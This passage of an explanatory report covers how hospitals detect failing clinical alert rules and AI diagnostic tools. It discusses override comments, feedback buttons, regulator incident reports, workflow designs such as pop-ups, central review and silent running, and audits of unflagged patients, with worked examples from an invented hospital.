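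A panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with the alert, so the team asked technical staff and clinicians about it. The technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The timing suggested that a policy change caused the jump, which came at about the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks and began requiring them only around high-risk patients.

Most of the overrides came from one site, which had more complex patients and infection rules than the others. Many of its bedside nurses were new to the role because of high staff turnover, and they felt that checking isolation precautions was not their job. The alert was originally meant for infection-control staff, and the team recommended sending it only to them, in a form that would not interrupt their work.

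The number of overrides revealed this problem. A chart of override rates might not have shown it, because the three rising alerts averaged 95.3%, compared with 95.0% for the eight steady ones.

### Searching override comments for malfunctions

Comments can explain why someone overrode an alert, but only if someone reads them. At Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham), the system stored comments for audit but did not send them to the people who maintained the alerts. A student researcher reviewing overrides happened to notice that some users had written furious comments. One user had answered an alert recommending a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, with "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug list had it in a separate class that the rule did not check.

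In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then searched the comments systematically. Of the 282 rules that produced at least one alert between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of these 120, a reviewer randomly sampled up to 50 comments and checked the complaints against the patient's record and the rule's logic. A second reviewer assessed the overall findings for each rule.

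The reviewers classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it should not have. They classed a rule as improvable if it had followed its logic but at least once failed to account for something important in the patient's record. For example, a reminder to check blood levels of the drug cyclosporine also fired for patients who used it only as eye drops, who don't need the test. The reviewers found 62 broken rules, or 22% of all active rules, and 13 improvable ones, which brought the total to 26.6%.

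A single wrong alert was enough for a rule to count as broken, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But the reviewers did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, so the number of malfunctions could be higher. Some faults were large. An alert about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the team corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

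Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules by how likely they were to be malfunctioning. The first used the share of a rule's alerts that received a comment. The second used the share of its comments that contained words, phrases or punctuation from a list of signs of annoyance. For the third, a person labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program, learned which words and word pairs went with each label. In the table, "malfunctions" includes both broken and improvable rules.

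| Ranking method | Malfunctions in top 20 | Malfunctions in top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 14 | 0.49 |
| Word list | 16 | 24 | 0.72 |
| Classifier | 17 | 26 | 0.74 |
| Random order, on average | about 12 | about 19 | 0.50 |

The classifier's 17 out of 20 is only about five more than a random order would have found, because most of the 120 rules had malfunctions. It is also only one more than the word list found, with much less work. The number of comments was no help in finding malfunctions, probably because many comments just describe the patient. Partners eventually decided that its staff could read every comment, and began sending them a daily email with the angry ones highlighted.

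Comments on alerts can reveal a rule that has been wrong since its launch. A chart of alert counts would miss such a rule because the count never changes. But nobody can comment on an alert that did not appear, so comments would not have revealed Boston's silent lead-test or thyroid-test failures.

### When comments are rare or meaningless

The method also depends on users writing something useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million rule-based drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. They had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation. They typed one for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh", which leaves about one readable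 comment for every 1,000 overrides.

The menu of override reasons was not much more informative. Physicians chose "physician approved override" 43% of the time and "no overridden reason selected" 38% of the time, and neither choice shows whether the alert was wrong. Some of the readable comments didn't show this either, such as one that said only that a consultant had ordered the drug.

Comments are much more common on some alerts than on others. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports 98 comments from 1,243 firings (about 8%) of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In the programme Rubins and colleagues describe, the rate was 1.8% at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. Drug alerts that fire several times for one prescription probably give doctors less reason to explain themselves than an occasional alert about a treatment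 decision. A hospital would therefore need to check whether its own comments are worth reading before relying on them.

### Feedback that reaches the people who maintain alerts

The programme at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt sent users' feedback to staff who could change the alerts. Rubins and colleagues say it lasted 30 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. Over those dates, the 623,270 override comments would come to about 500 a day across both organisations. Software highlighted likely complaints among these comments in a daily email, while comments on the feedback form went to the team immediately. Staff checked complaints against patients' records and tried to reply to everyone who used the form.

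The form helped one site catch a faulty new alert. The alert was supposed to warn anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact dangerously with anaesthetic drugs. Someone preparing an information sheet about it changed the rule to fire for every adult in order to get a screenshot, and the change went live by mistake. Complaints arrived through the form within minutes of the clinics opening, before the help desk passed on the same complaint. The team fixed the rule within four hours of the mistake. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day after the fix.

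A single comment can expose a less obvious fault. One user overrode an alert before heart surgery, commenting that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The drug was again carvedilol, which this time was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers. After the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

Complaints don't always show what is wrong, however. When one of the sites launched a set of eight rule-based sepsis alerts, users kept replying that their patients did not have sepsis. The team concluded that the main problem was a lack of explanation, and added the vital signs, test results and risk factors that had triggered each alert. Clinicians seemed to like the new version better, but the alerts fired just as often. Rubins and colleagues do not report whether the alerts became more accurate, and a drop in complaints would show only that users were happier.

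The researchers sampled 100 comments from each channel. About two-thirds described a problem with the alert, including 19% that said it should not have fired and 14% that said it had reached the wrong person. Most of the rest gave a clinical reason for the override (22%) or supplied what the alert had asked for (10%), and 5% were compliments. The daily email probably contained a smaller share of complaints than the sample, because half of the sample came from the feedback form, which produced fewer than one in 200 comments. Staff still had to read the ordinary notes to find the comments that needed action.

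Language models could reduce that work. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarize 3,919 override comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt, listing the main reasons for overriding each alert, with examples. Two physicians summarized the same comments, and five experts rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The model's summaries scored higher than the physicians' for completeness (3.4 vs. 2.7) and about the same for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers found no invented content.

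The experts rated the summaries, but nobody tested whether the summaries helped anyone find a malfunction. A good summary of common reasons could easily leave out the one comment about carvedilol. Asking a model to list every comment that contradicts the alert's logic would be a better way to find malfunctions, though the study did not try it.

All of these comment studies concerned rule-based alerts. Rubins and colleagues left out predictive models because neither organisation yet had an equivalent way to collect feedback on them. Comments on those models would also be harder to interpret. If a rule flags a patient as not taking a beta blocker and the patient is taking one, the rule is wrong. But when the invented hospital's sepsis tool is working normally, 78% of its alerts are for patients without sepsis, so a reviewer should expect to read "not septic". A sudden run of such comments from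 one ward would be more informative.

### Incident reports to regulators

Regulators can collect reports of failures from many hospitals, while each hospital sees only its own. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any death or serious injury that their medical device may have caused, and about any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians.

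Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 of these reports about machine-learning devices, covering 2015 to October 2021. A patient was harmed in 16% of the reports, and someone prevented harm in 4%. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266. Most reports concerned problems with getting data into the device, such as a scan that stopped halfway, and only 25 involved an incorrect result from the algorithm. Mistakes in using a device accounted for 7% of reports, but 56% of those described harm, compared with 13% of reports about faults in the device itself.

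Later analyses found that many reports contain too little information to show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports. Of these, 108 described a problem possibly related to AI, and 148 gave too little detail to tell.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to AI devices. None included where the event happened, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Two were filed as deaths, but both deaths were apparently unrelated to the device.

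Two types of product, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Their breakdown by product type doesn't support that figure, since the four largest types add up to 82%, but the reports are clearly concentrated in a few types. This doesn't show that those products are unsafe, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

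Only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those studied, had any incident reports, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, but 22 of these had no matching report or notice.

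Some records may exist under another name. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how inconsistent device names and the lack of codes for AI make these databases hard to search. An absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is working.

Drift is especially unlikely to appear in such reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. One in five such patients should be healthy, so this is not necessarily an error. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, the device's estimates are badly wrong. Nobody could see that from a report about one patient, and the FDA's system is not designed to record a gradual change in a device's patients or data as an event in itself.

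Counting reports doesn't give a failure rate either, because the databases don't record how often people use each device. Ten reports could come from 1,000 uses or from a million. The number of uses would not be enough on its own, because a failure leads to a report only if someone notices it and decides to report it:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures reported

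Suppose two hospitals each use a different tool 100,000 times.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share noticed | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those reported | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 5 | 20 |

Tool A fails five times as often as tool B but produces a quarter as many reports. A single tool can also start to fail more often while producing fewer reports. If its failure rate doubled while the share of failures that users noticed fell by two-thirds, the number of reports would fall by a third. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a tool unhelpful may just ignore it, and have no particular reason to tell the manufacturer.

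## Workflow designs that help or hinder the catching of errors

A doctor who quietly ignores a poor tool leaves little evidence of the problem. How much others can learn about it depends partly on the hospital's decisions about who sees the tool's output, when they see it and how they must respond. Hospitals usually make these decisions to save time or reduce alert fatigue, but each one also makes some failures easier to notice and others harder.

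### Pop-ups and passive displays

A pop-up interrupts clinicians until they respond to it. A passive display, such as an icon or a ward list, waits until someone looks.

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared two ways of alerting clinicians in a randomised trial at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics. A statistical model used each patient's record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the clinician saw either a pop-up and an icon or only the icon, which showed the same message when the clinician hovered over it. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up and 4% of the 307 with only the icon.

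Some clinicians may have responded to the pop-up with little more than a click. When they decided to do an assessment, they documented one in 63 of 121 pop-up visits, compared with 11 of 12 icon visits. But few clinicians acted on the icon, so they had hardly any chance to judge the model through it. They left 27 comments on the pop-up and 13 on the icon.

Neither version would have shown clinicians whether the risk estimates were accurate. The average estimate was about 3.4%, so if the estimates were accurate, about 19 suicide attempts would be expected among the 561 patients within 30 days. The researchers found none in the records. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals, but the model may also overestimate risk in these clinics. The 71 clinicians saw an average of about eight of these patients each, too few for any of them to have noticed an overestimate.

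Hospitals can use pop-ups for some staff and passive notices for others. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* (Tan, Durbin and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule-based tool at NYU Langone Health that identifies emergency patients who might benefit from palliative care. Doctors get pop-ups, while social workers and care managers get passive notices. One of the pop-ups appears an hour after a doctor takes on the patient, which gives the doctor time to form a view first. The paper does not test these design choices.

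A passive display can also let clinicians record cases that the software misses. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes a sepsis icon in an intensive-care unit at the Mayo Clinic. The icon turns yellow when the software detects severe sepsis, and clinicians can switch it on themselves when they suspect sepsis that the software has not detected. A hospital could count these manual activations to see whether possible misses were becoming more common, although the count would leave out patients whom the clinicians also missed.

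### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to reduce alerts is to raise the score that triggers one. Suppose the invented hospital does this, and its sepsis tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% while its specificity rises from 85% to 95%. The tool now produces 155 alerts (60 true and 95 false) instead of 365, and PPV rises from 22% to 39%. Clinicians would probably experience the change as an improvement, even though the tool now misses 40 septic patients instead of 20, as many as after the fall in sensitivity described earlier.

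Some of those 20 extra misses might only be delays, because a patient's score often rises as the illness gets worse. Excess alerts would also stand out more, since fewer alerts are false to begin with. A missing alert would be harder to notice, because clinicians would be used to seeing septic patients without one.

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a system of 21 hospitals, accepted this trade-off in a programme that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, report that the programme's model, a form of logistic regression, triggers an alert when the estimated risk of deterioration within 12 hours reaches 8%. This produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, but the model detects only 49% of deteriorations, so ward staff would be wrong to be reassured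 by the absence of an alert.

Hospitals often judge a new threshold by how many alerts it would remove. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* found that slightly raising the thresholds in a home-monitoring programme could remove many alerts, and it describes the expected clinical consequences as limited. It also reports that the programme had seen no serious adverse events, but the old thresholds were in use at the time. Testing whether a higher threshold is safe requires following the patients who no longer trigger an alert.

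Alerts can also become too rare. In a British programme that used implanted heart devices to warn of heart failure, each community nurse received fewer than five high-risk alerts a year. *Use of CIED Generated Heart Failure Risk Score (HFRS) Alerts* reports that some nurses felt unfamiliar with the procedure and were reluctant to engage with the data. One suggestion was that staff look at lower-risk alerts, without acting on them, to stay in practice.

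### Sending alerts to a central team first

At Kaiser, alerts go to specially trained nurses working remotely rather than to ward staff. These nurses review the record of each flagged patient and call a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The remote nurses then follow the patient's progress, so they learn more about what happened than a ward nurse who goes off shift.

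Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals that had the programme with similar patients at hospitals that did not have it yet. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Only the order of the first three hospitals was randomised. Hospitals in the programme also had rapid-response nurses on duty at all hours with no regular patients of their own, and Kaiser Permanente credits workflow and collaboration among staff as well as the software. The result therefore supports the programme as a whole, not specifically the decision to hide alerts from the wards.

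Sending alerts to a response team does not guarantee a benefit. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* covered 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The software either sent alerts to the rapid-response team or hid them, and about 18% of patients in each group went to intensive care. The trial was too small to rule out a drop in deaths like the one at Kaiser. Some central teams have more authority to act. *UCHealth’s virtual health center* reports that remote physicians at UCHealth in Colorado can order fluids and antibiotics for patients with suspected sepsis. It cites earlier results showing fewer sepsis deaths and faster antibiotics.

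The clearest figures on filtering alerts come from rule-based drug alerts. *Tackling alert fatigue with a semi-automated clinical decision support system* (Dahmke, Fiumefreddo and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 669-bed hospital in Aarau, Switzerland, where software generated 10,556 alerts in 2021. It sent 619 straight to physicians. Another 3,394 ended on their own before a pharmacist reviewed them, which is usually an advantage of waiting. Pharmacists assessed the remaining 6,543 and passed on 2,231. They judged most of the others correct but irrelevant to the patient, and only 135 technically false. Physicians received 2,850 notifications, 73% fewer than if every alert had reached them.

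Physicians accepted 89.8% of the direct alerts and 68.4% of those that pharmacists had reviewed. Dahmke and colleagues point out that the hospital had chosen which alerts to send directly partly based on whether physicians had accepted them in the past. The lower rate for reviewed alerts therefore does not mean that review made them worse.

The pharmacists assessed about 17 alerts a day. At that rate, a central team would see 490 alerts in a month, enough to detect the fall in PPV from 22% to 17% in the earlier example if the team also learned the outcomes. An individual physician would need years to detect it. But physicians never saw the 135 false alerts, and a good filter can hide a much larger failure from them.

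Suppose a central nurse in the invented hospital passes on 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. Suppose also that the tool's false alerts double from 285 to 570, while it still flags 80 septic patients.

| | Alerts the central nurse sees | Share that are true | Alerts the wards see | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 365 | 22% | 158 | 46% |
| After | 650 | 12% | 243 | 30% |

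Ward staff would notice more alerts, but those alerts would still be more accurate than the unfiltered ones were before the failure. If the central nurse said nothing, ward staff might conclude that the tool was working well and that there were more alerts because the month was busy. The filter also stops eight of the 80 true alerts from reaching the wards, so the wards receive no alert for 28 septic patients instead of 20.

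Both groups have trouble noticing when alerts are missing. The central team sees only patients whom the tool has flagged, and ward staff may not know what it is supposed to flag. In the Swiss survey, 48 of 152 physicians said they had received no alert in the past year. On average, 61% said they did not know a given rule existed. Few of them would notice if it stopped working. When physicians get alerts through a nurse, as with COMPOSER in San Diego, those who hear nothing also cannot tell whether the tool found nothing or the nurse dismissed its warning.

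Central review can move alert fatigue from physicians to pharmacists. In *Development and implementation of "Check of Medication Appropriateness" (CMA)*, hospital pharmacists found only 8% of 39,481 rule-based alerts clinically relevant, so they checked about 12 alerts for each relevant one. The ratio was better in *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck*, where 447 alerts led to 90 interventions. *Development and retrospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system* suggests that alerts with a low positive predictive value can still be worth keeping for high-risk situations if pharmacists have time to examine each one. If they don't, they may start to dismiss alerts as quickly as the physicians did, and nobody later in the process would know.

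### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Hospitals can show an AI's answer alongside the case from the start, or only after the clinician has recorded a judgment. If the clinician goes first, the software can save both answers, so the hospital can measure any disagreement between them.

In an experiment that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 40 clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals each read 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once alone and once with the AI's diagnosis and a confidence rating shown beside the scan from the start. The two rounds were two weeks apart, in random order. Accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with the AI, and average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds per scan. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings with the AI, a clinician who had been right alone followed a wrong AI answer. Those readings made up 45.5% of all mistakes with the AI, although every clinician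 interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

We can also use the published breakdown to estimate how much disagreement each design would record. Clinicians' unaided readings disagreed with the AI's, with one right and the other wrong, in 17.7% of cases. When clinicians could see the AI's answer, the figure was 6.7%. The table shows what would happen if the AI's error rate doubled from about 9% to 18%.

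| | As in the experiment | AI errors double, clinicians catch the same share | AI errors double, clinicians catch half that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the clinician's unaided reading | 17.7% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Disagreement with the clinician's final answer | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% |

If clinicians record their own readings before they see the AI's output, the hospital can detect a decline in the AI by counting how often the two disagree. It can do this the same day, without waiting for outcomes. Because the AI can't influence these readings, the method works even if clinicians check its output less carefully as it gets worse. In that case, disagreement between the AI and their final answers hardly changes, though it shows the decline clearly if they stay alert.

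A rise in disagreement does not show whether the AI or the clinician is wrong, though. When the AI disagreed with a clinician's unaided reading, the clinician was wrong about 60% of the time. Harder cases could also increase disagreement, and an error that the AI and the clinician both make would not produce any.

Recording a judgment first would probably use up most of the time that the AI saves, since the clinician has to read the whole case alone. It may also make clinicians less willing to change their minds, since the Kenyan clinicians tended to keep to plans they had already written down. It is less certain that this order improves the final decision. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that researchers mostly recommend remedies for bias without evaluating them. The review does mention one experiment on designs that make people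 think before they accept an AI's answer.

The AI can also act as a second reader that displays a message only when its answer differs from the clinician's, as in one version of the pharmacy experiment. This design adds no time when the two agree, and it creates a record of every disagreement. But it gives no warning when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. Clinicians who see no message also can't tell whether the AI agreed or had stopped working. A small mark confirming that the AI had checked the case would solve that problem, but it would add one more thing to the screen. Clinicians who expect a second reader to catch their mistakes may also read less carefully.

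### Withholding doubtful outputs

If clinicians tend to follow an AI's wrong answers, a hospital could hide the answers most likely to be wrong. In the knee experiment, the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them when its score fell between about 0.10 and 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 16 of the 200 scans had scores in that range.

They then estimated the results if clinicians had read those 16 scans without the AI, by substituting each clinician's unaided answer. The AI then turned 77 correct diagnoses into wrong ones, down from 132, and still corrected 806 wrong diagnoses, down from 833. Total mistakes fell by 8.6%, from 290 to 265. This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the range using the same readings on which they tested it, so the benefit would probably be smaller with new scans.

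Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used emergency department records from two American hospitals to simulate software that withholds some of a model's predictions. A second model, called an auditor, estimated which predictions were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and these were withheld. When the main model was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians who saw the remaining predictions did better than clinicians working alone. But the simulated clinicians followed fixed rules, such as always accepting a warning that a patient over 65 was sicker than they had thought. Real clinicians might respond differently once they knew that the software was hiding some predictions. Withholding also makes less sense when the model is much better than its users, because even its doubtful predictions may be better than theirs.

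The main danger is that users may mistake a withheld output for a negative result. If a sepsis tool shows nothing in place of a doubtful score, the nurse will probably assume the patient is at low risk. A message such as "no reliable prediction" would avoid that. Withholding outputs would also hide some of the tool's errors from users, who might then trust it more than they should. The hospital could compensate by tracking how many outputs the software withholds, since a sudden rise might mean patients or data have changed. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor trained on past data may not work well on new data, so it could fail at the same time as the model it checks.

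### Silent running and periods without the tool

In a silent run, a tool produces outputs for real patients, but clinicians don't see them. Staff can then compare the outputs with what happened. The team testing Google's mammography AI used a silent run and found within about two weeks that the tool would have recalled too many women. Walsh and colleagues ran their suicide-risk model silently before the trial and expected about 15 patients a week in each group. The trial enrolled about 11, close enough for the estimate to be useful for planning.

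Silent running also provides the cleanest baseline for judging later declines, because clinicians have not yet changed any outcomes by acting on the alerts. While it lasts, patients get no benefit from a tool that may work, and staff must spend time checking outcomes. A silent run can't show how clinicians will respond to alerts or reveal failures that begin after launch. A hospital could repeat it before each update by running the new version silently beside the old one and listing the patients whom only one version flags.

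Planned periods without the tool test whether clinicians still do better with it and how well they do alone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list studies of planned downtime among the research still needed. The Danish colonoscopy trial, which alternated two-week periods with and without AI, offers a practical model. Suppose a centre's endoscopists find adenomas in 50% of procedures with the software and 40% without it. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the centre would need about 300 procedures with the software and 300 without it. Ten endoscopists each doing ten procedures a week could complete all 600 in six weeks.

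If the software worked that well, the 300 procedures without it would leave about 30 patients with undetected adenomas. That is serious harm for a routine check, and shorter periods without the software would make more sense if the centre could combine its results with those of other centres. The centre could also run the software with its marks hidden from the endoscopists, then compare those marks with what they found unaided. This would help to show whether a disappointing result came from the software or from weaker unaided skills.

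### Feedback buttons and local performance figures

With the feedback faces at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt, users can report a fault with a click and get a reply from someone who can fix it. The reply tells the clinician whether the tool was wrong, and it is often the only feedback they will get on that case. It should also encourage further reports, though this is unproven. The drawback is that staff must spend time investigating and answering the reports.

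Clinicians' comments on alerts may not be informative even when commenting is easy. In the suicide-screening trial, clinicians commented on 40 of the 596 visits. Of those comments, 32 were about whether they had screened the patient or what the result was, and only four said the alert was inappropriate. Feedback buttons are also usually inside the alert, so clinicians can't use them to report an alert that never appeared. A separate button in the patient's chart would help if the clinician recognised the problem.

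Hospitals can also show clinicians how a tool is performing locally. At NYU Langone, Tan and colleagues checked a dashboard each week that showed how often each alert fired, how many consultations followed and why users overrode it, and they reported to emergency department leaders every two weeks. However, the alert and consultation figures measure activity, and both could stay level while the tool became less accurate.

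A note beside the alert saying how many recent alerts were correct would be more useful to a nurse, but small numbers make it unreliable. The invented hospital's PPV of 22%, based on 365 alerts, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 27%. For a clinician with 18 alerts, four of them true, the interval is about 6% to 48%. A hospital could combine several wards or months, but a new decline would take longer to appear. A display that showed only PPV might also reassure clinicians about a tool whose sensitivity had fallen sharply.

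### Checking patients the tool did not flag

The direct way to find missed cases is to choose unflagged patients at random and read their records. The reviewer should not see the tool's score, and should use the same criteria to decide whether each patient had the condition.

In the invented hospital, the tool normally misses 20 septic patients among 1,635 whom it does not flag, or 1.2%. After its sensitivity falls to 60%, it misses 40 among 1,655, or 2.4%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the change, the calculation is:

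n = [1.645√(0.0122 × 0.9878) + 0.842√(0.0242 × 0.9758)]² / (0.0242 − 0.0122)² ≈ 675

Based on the unrounded rates, reviewers who read 675 charts would expect to find about eight missed cases if the tool was working normally and 16 if its performance had declined. They could investigate whenever they found 14 or more, which would happen only about 4% of the time if the tool had not changed. At ten minutes per chart, the audit would take one person about three weeks.

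A hospital with a reliable list of septic patients could detect the same decline from only 29 of them, but such lists usually depend on a clinician recognising and recording the sepsis. A random audit can also find the patients most likely to come to harm, those whom both the tool and the clinicians missed.

Reviewing mainly higher-risk patients would reduce the work. Suppose 330 of the unflagged patients had blood cultures, and they include 18 of the 20 missed cases before the decline and 36 of the 40 after it. Reviewers would then need only about 136 charts from this group. But clinicians presumably ordered those cultures because they suspected infection, so this audit would mainly find cases that someone had already noticed. Adding a smaller random sample of the other patients would offer some protection against a failure nobody suspected.

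### When no radiologist reads the image

The need for such audits is greatest when no clinician checks the AI's output. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss systems that would report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist. They are attractive in Britain, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. British rules still require a human to sign each report, although one product, made by Oxipit, has European certification for autonomous reporting.

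Hospitals normally check radiology by comparing one reading with another, which is impossible if there is no human reading. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. They don't expect adverse event reports to be enough.

Studies have found sensitivities above 99% for this task, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 4,000 are abnormal, and its AI has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. The AI reports 3,040 as normal, and 40 of those reports are wrong. If sensitivity fell to 98%, 80 of 3,080 would be wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, radiologists would need to read about 630 of the X-rays reported as normal, or about a fifth of the reading the AI had saved them.

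Detecting a rise in dangerous errors would be much harder. If only one in ten of the missed abnormalities were serious, such as a possible cancer, their number would rise from four to eight. To detect that increase, radiologists would need to read about 6,400 X-rays, more than twice as many as the AI had reported as normal. A hospital would do better to check the earlier X-rays of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, though it might wait months or years for the diagnoses.

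The audit also depends on radiologists reading the selected images as carefully as any others. If they know the AI has called an image normal, they may be inclined to agree. Mixing these images unmarked into the ordinary worklist would reduce that risk. It would also let radiologists keep some of their experience with normal X-rays, which Nash and colleagues worry they could lose. Reviewers would also need an agreed definition of "normal", which the field still lacks. One radiologist may ignore a chronic change that another would report, and the audit would count that difference of opinion as an AI error.

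### Which designs expose which failures

The table shows how each design affects the chance that someone notices a failure. "Wrong advice" covers incorrect diagnoses, recommendations and reports.

| Design | Excess alerts | Missing alerts | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | Easier to notice, until users stop reading | No help | Easier, if users read it |
| Passive display | Harder, because few users look | No help, unless users can mark missed cases | Harder |
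| Higher threshold | Easier, because false alerts stand out | Harder, because more misses are normal | Little effect |
| Central team first | Easier for the team, harder for the wards | Harder for both | Easier for the team, harder for the wards |
| Clinician decides first | Easier | Easier, if the clinician spots the case | Easier, unless both are wrong |
| AI shown first | Depends on how carefully users check | Harder, if users rely on the AI | Harder, if users follow the AI |
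| AI as second reader | Easier | Harder, because silence looks like agreement | Easier, unless both are wrong |
| Doubtful outputs withheld | Harder, unless the hospital counts them | Harder, if a blank looks like a negative result | Harder, unless the hospital counts them |
| Silent running | Easier, before launch or an update | Easier, if staff check unflagged patients | Easier, before launch or an update |
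| Planned periods without the tool | Only through a change in overall results | Only through a change in overall results | Only through a change in overall results |
| One-click feedback with a reply | Easier | Only if the button works without an alert | Easier for obvious errors |
| Recent local performance | Easier, once outcomes are known | Only if the figures include audited misses | Easier, once outcomes are known |
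| Random audit of unflagged patients | No help | Easier | Easier for false reports of "normal" |

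## Monitoring that does not depend on clinicians noticing

A hospital's records contain every score a tool has produced, the data behind it and many of the patients' outcomes. Much of this is invisible to clinicians at the bedside, but analysts can combine the records across wards and shifts and test them for changes. They can check the tool's inputs and outputs on the same day, but must wait for patients' outcomes to measure its accuracy.

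### Checking inputs, outputs and outcomes

An input check compares recent data with data from a period when the tool was working well. Guan and colleagues express this as a rule for when to investigate:

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

P_ref is the distribution of an input in the reference period, and P_cur is its distribution in a recent window. δ is the distance between them, and ε is a threshold the hospital sets in advance.

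The check can be as simple as counting the scores a tool calculates without a particular laboratory result. In one version of the invented hospital, the sepsis tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, perhaps because a laboratory result reached it too late. Suppose the share of patients scored without that result rose from 5% to 30%. With 2,000 patients a month, the count would rise from about 3 a day to 20. An analyst could see that within a day or two, without knowing who had sepsis. Such a check would suit the four systems Kopanitsa followed, whose performance fell as more data were missing or late.

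But a change in inputs doesn't always make a tool worse, and tools can also get worse without one. If a hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, for example, patients with the same vital signs may have different outcomes. Feng and colleagues also warn against reading too much into charts of "variable importance", which show how much weight a model gives each input. A rise in an input's importance shows that its values have changed, but the input may have become less useful for predicting the outcome.

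Analysts can also track a tool's outputs, such as its average score, its confidence or the share of patients it flags. Alert counts are the most familiar example, but they would barely show the fall in sensitivity at the invented hospital.

Only outcomes show directly whether a tool is accurate, and they can take weeks. Feng and colleagues suggest using an earlier outcome as a warning. For instance, a hospital could test how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival at five days. The earlier outcome doesn't have to be a perfect substitute, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

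The hospital also has to choose the right measure of accuracy. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual standard, but when an oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were right, most turned out to be wrong.

### Adding up small departures

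A monthly figure can easily hide a modest decline because chance moves it up and down. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures from normal performance until chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A simple version for missed sepsis cases updates a running score after each septic patient:

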